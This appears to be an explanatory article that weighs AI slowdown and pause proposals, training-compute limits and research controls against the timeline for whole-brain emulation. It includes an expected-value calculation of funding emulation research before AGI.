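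The pause also has to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped without enforcing the pause elsewhere, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. At three times today's pace, neuroscientists would complete work that now takes one and a half years in the first case and about six years in the second.

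### Slowing AI without stopping it

Bostrom doubted in 2002 that governments could fully enforce a ban on a dangerous technology. Nielsen replies that imperfect bans still help, just as locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. Public opposition seems to have delayed or stopped some nuclear technologies despite their commercial value. A government could also exploit a monopoly such as that of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates the market for the most advanced chip-printing machines. Nielsen thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up.

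Slowing AI research might be enough for emulation to arrive first. If neuroscience moves at three times today's pace, emulation takes 7.3 years. If AGI is 10 years away at today's pace, emulation arrives first as long as AI research averages less than about 1.4 times that pace, so governments would only have to prevent a large acceleration. If AGI is 5 years away, the limit falls to about 0.7, and AI research would have to become slower than it is today.

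The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a slowdown of this kind. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports the group's view that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

If emulation needs another 22 years of work at today's pace, finishing it by the end of 2030 would require neuroscience to average 5.5 times that pace, which is above the assumed limit of 5. Finishing by the end of 2040 would require only about 1.6 times. But AGI would arrive before superintelligence, so emulations might arrive in time to help with superintelligence and still be later than AGI.

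*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sets out a plan for a deal under which governments would forbid rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research. Data centres that train the most advanced models would publish their methods, and companies in several countries could reach similar levels of capability. If the deal broke down, the rivals would destroy computing hardware built since it began, for example with kill switches that each side controlled in the other's data centres. Developers would then restart without a large stock of new chips, which could preserve some of the time gained.

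Semafor reports that people who favour faster AI progress have criticized the plan and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right about the danger, a slowdown would delay useful technologies for little benefit. Scher and colleagues concede that their stricter agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and end the American lead in AI. The agreement could also help authoritarian governments, since it would centralize computing and track researchers. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use badly designed controls to slow every company except one it favoured.

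As of December 2026, no government has adopted either plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that there was no political will for their plan, and suggested building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Why limiting large training runs may not be enough

The simplest way to slow AI would be to limit the computing power developers may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. They do not think a limit on training would be enough, because developers could keep improving their algorithms.

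They cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year, so models would keep improving under a fixed limit. To hold capability steady, regulators would have to lower the limit at the same rate, from 10^24 to 10^22 operations in about four years. By the end of a 7.3-year pause, the limit would have to be about 3,000 times lower than at the start, and regulators might have to monitor much smaller collections of chips. If efficiency doubled every 4.5 months, the faster rate that Chan and colleagues use, the limit would have to fall to 10^22 in two and a half years.

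Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer alone reduced the required operations about sevenfold, according to the same research. Another discovery of that size could make a carefully chosen limit obsolete with little warning.

Existing AI systems could do much of this research. A company could run copies of a model it had already trained, have them look for better algorithms in small experiments, and use the results to improve the same model after its main training. None of this needs a training run above the limit, and the company could use chips it would otherwise have devoted to larger models. AI's feedback loop might then continue, and perhaps accelerate.

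Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research as well. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the most dangerous work, so governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. Chan and colleagues suggest preparing ways to pause particular automated research jobs inside data centres and limiting how much capabilities may increase in a given period. These measures act on the feedback loop more directly than limits on training do.

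Strict controls on AI research could also slow emulation. Scher and colleagues would let the restrictions expand to other approaches to AI that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Emulation requires knowing the rules by which synapses change, and those rules could also be the basis of such an approach. Governments might have to license laboratories to study them and keep some of the findings secret. Researchers would then find it harder to share results and recruit staff, so neuroscience might not reach three times today's pace.

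### When to pause

A later pause would give neuroscientists better tools. Suppose AI research continues for two more years while neuroscience moves at three times today's pace, completing 6 of the 22 years of work. If the better tools then raise that to four times today's pace, the remaining 16 years of work take 4 years. If the pause has a 10 percent annual hazard of ending, it has a 67 percent chance of lasting long enough, compared with 48 percent if it starts now.

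Scher and colleagues argue against waiting because nobody can reliably predict when AI systems will become dangerous. Once developers have trained a system that can automate much of AI research, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would require more invasive monitoring. In the example, waiting improves emulation's chances only if the risk of acting too late is below about 28 percent. Some forecasts put nearly full automation at the end of 2027, so it would be hard to be confident that the risk is that low.

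### Preparing for emulation after AGI

People who doubt that anyone will pause AI in time could accept that AGI will come first and prepare to build emulations soon afterwards. With help from very capable AI systems, a team might need only about a year to build one. An emulation could still be useful if governments had halted further AI development before superintelligence.

Some of the preparation is legal work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should start early on designing institutions for new areas of government, including the rights of digital beings, because some opportunities to act will close before superintelligent AI can advise anyone. For emulation, lawmakers could decide who may copy a person, who may run the copy and how to protect it from abuse. This work would be cheap and would not help AI developers build AGI.

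The case for technical preparation is weaker, because AI systems could redo much of the research after AGI. djbinder's 2026 post estimates what a $100 million investment before AGI would achieve. It assumes that governments halt AI development after AGI and that emulations then take T = 12 months to build. The earlier investment saves Δ months. It makes a difference only if the halt collapses after an emulation would be ready with the investment but before one would be ready without it. If the halt has a constant hazard h of collapsing each month, the chance of this is about

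hΔ × e^(−hT)

A very stable halt lasts long enough anyway, and a very unstable one collapses before any emulation is ready. The chance is greatest when h = 1/T, so that the halt lasts 12 months on average. It then equals

Δ / (eT)

where e is about 2.718. djbinder takes Δ to be 0.3 months, or about nine days. If AGI is 10 years away, for example, all the emulation research done before then might save two months, and $100 million would pay for about 15 percent of it. The highest possible chance that the investment makes a difference is therefore 0.3 / (2.718 × 12), or about 0.9 percent.

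The hazard is unlikely to have exactly the best value, so djbinder reduces the chance to 0.3 percent. The post then assumes a 10 percent chance that emulations are useful in principle and, if they are, a 10 percent chance that the world can agree to a halt. If both hold, it assumes that having emulations before the halt collapses lowers existential risk by 10 percentage points. Multiplying these numbers gives a reduction of 0.0003 percentage points for $100 million, or 0.003 percentage points per $1 billion at the same rate.

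### How much the calculation depends on its inputs

The calculation multiplies its inputs, so a different estimate of any one of them can change the conclusion. The table leaves the other assumptions unchanged.

| Change | Reduction in existential risk per $1 billion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| djbinder's inputs | 0.003 |
| Emulations take 24 months to build | 0.0015 |
| The investment saves 3 months | 0.03 |
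| Emulations are 50% likely to be useful, and a halt is then 50% likely | 0.075 |
| Both of the last two changes | 0.75 |

djbinder thinks a $10 million investment might be worthwhile, at 0.015 percentage points per $1 billion, because the first few grants would save the most time per dollar. A $1 billion investment achieves only 0.0005 percentage points and looks like a poor use of money. A $100 million investment that saved three months would achieve twice as much per dollar as the $10 million one.

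The time saved is probably the easiest input to dispute. The post assumes that nobody can usefully do much functionalization before AI is close to AGI. But it also estimates that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million. If a million were enough, a single investment could buy the whole dataset, which might save up to three months after AGI by avoiding one round of growing neurons.

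A dataset collected this early could also be useless if it recorded the wrong molecules. If it had a 20 percent chance of saving three months and otherwise saved nothing, it would save 0.6 months on average, only twice djbinder's figure.

The 10 percent chance that emulations are useful seems harder to raise. By djbinder's estimates, an hour of an emulated expert's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. One percent of the AI chips projected for the end of 2027 could run only about 50 emulations, and a government could hire 50 more trusted human supervisors for far less.

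djbinder also considers two uses that would not require many copies. Engineers could gradually make an emulated person more intelligent, in the hope of producing a superintelligence with human values. But even small chemical changes can alter a person's character, and this would be a much larger change. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values, but they can already interview people and study language models trained on human writing. The second use would be cheaper, though the results might come too late to affect important decisions.

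A pause before AGI would make early research much more valuable, because AI systems could not soon redo it. If neuroscience moves at three times today's pace, emulation takes about 88 months, and doing a year's worth of today's work in advance saves 4 months. The chance that those 4 months determine whether emulation arrives first is at most 4 / (2.718 × 88), or about 1.7 percent.

At the field's current budget of about $30 million a year, each dollar is about six times as likely to make a difference as in djbinder's calculation. This estimate is optimistic because new money would take years to produce results. Still, a donor who expects governments to pause AI before AGI has much more reason to pay for emulation research now than one who expects them to act only afterwards.
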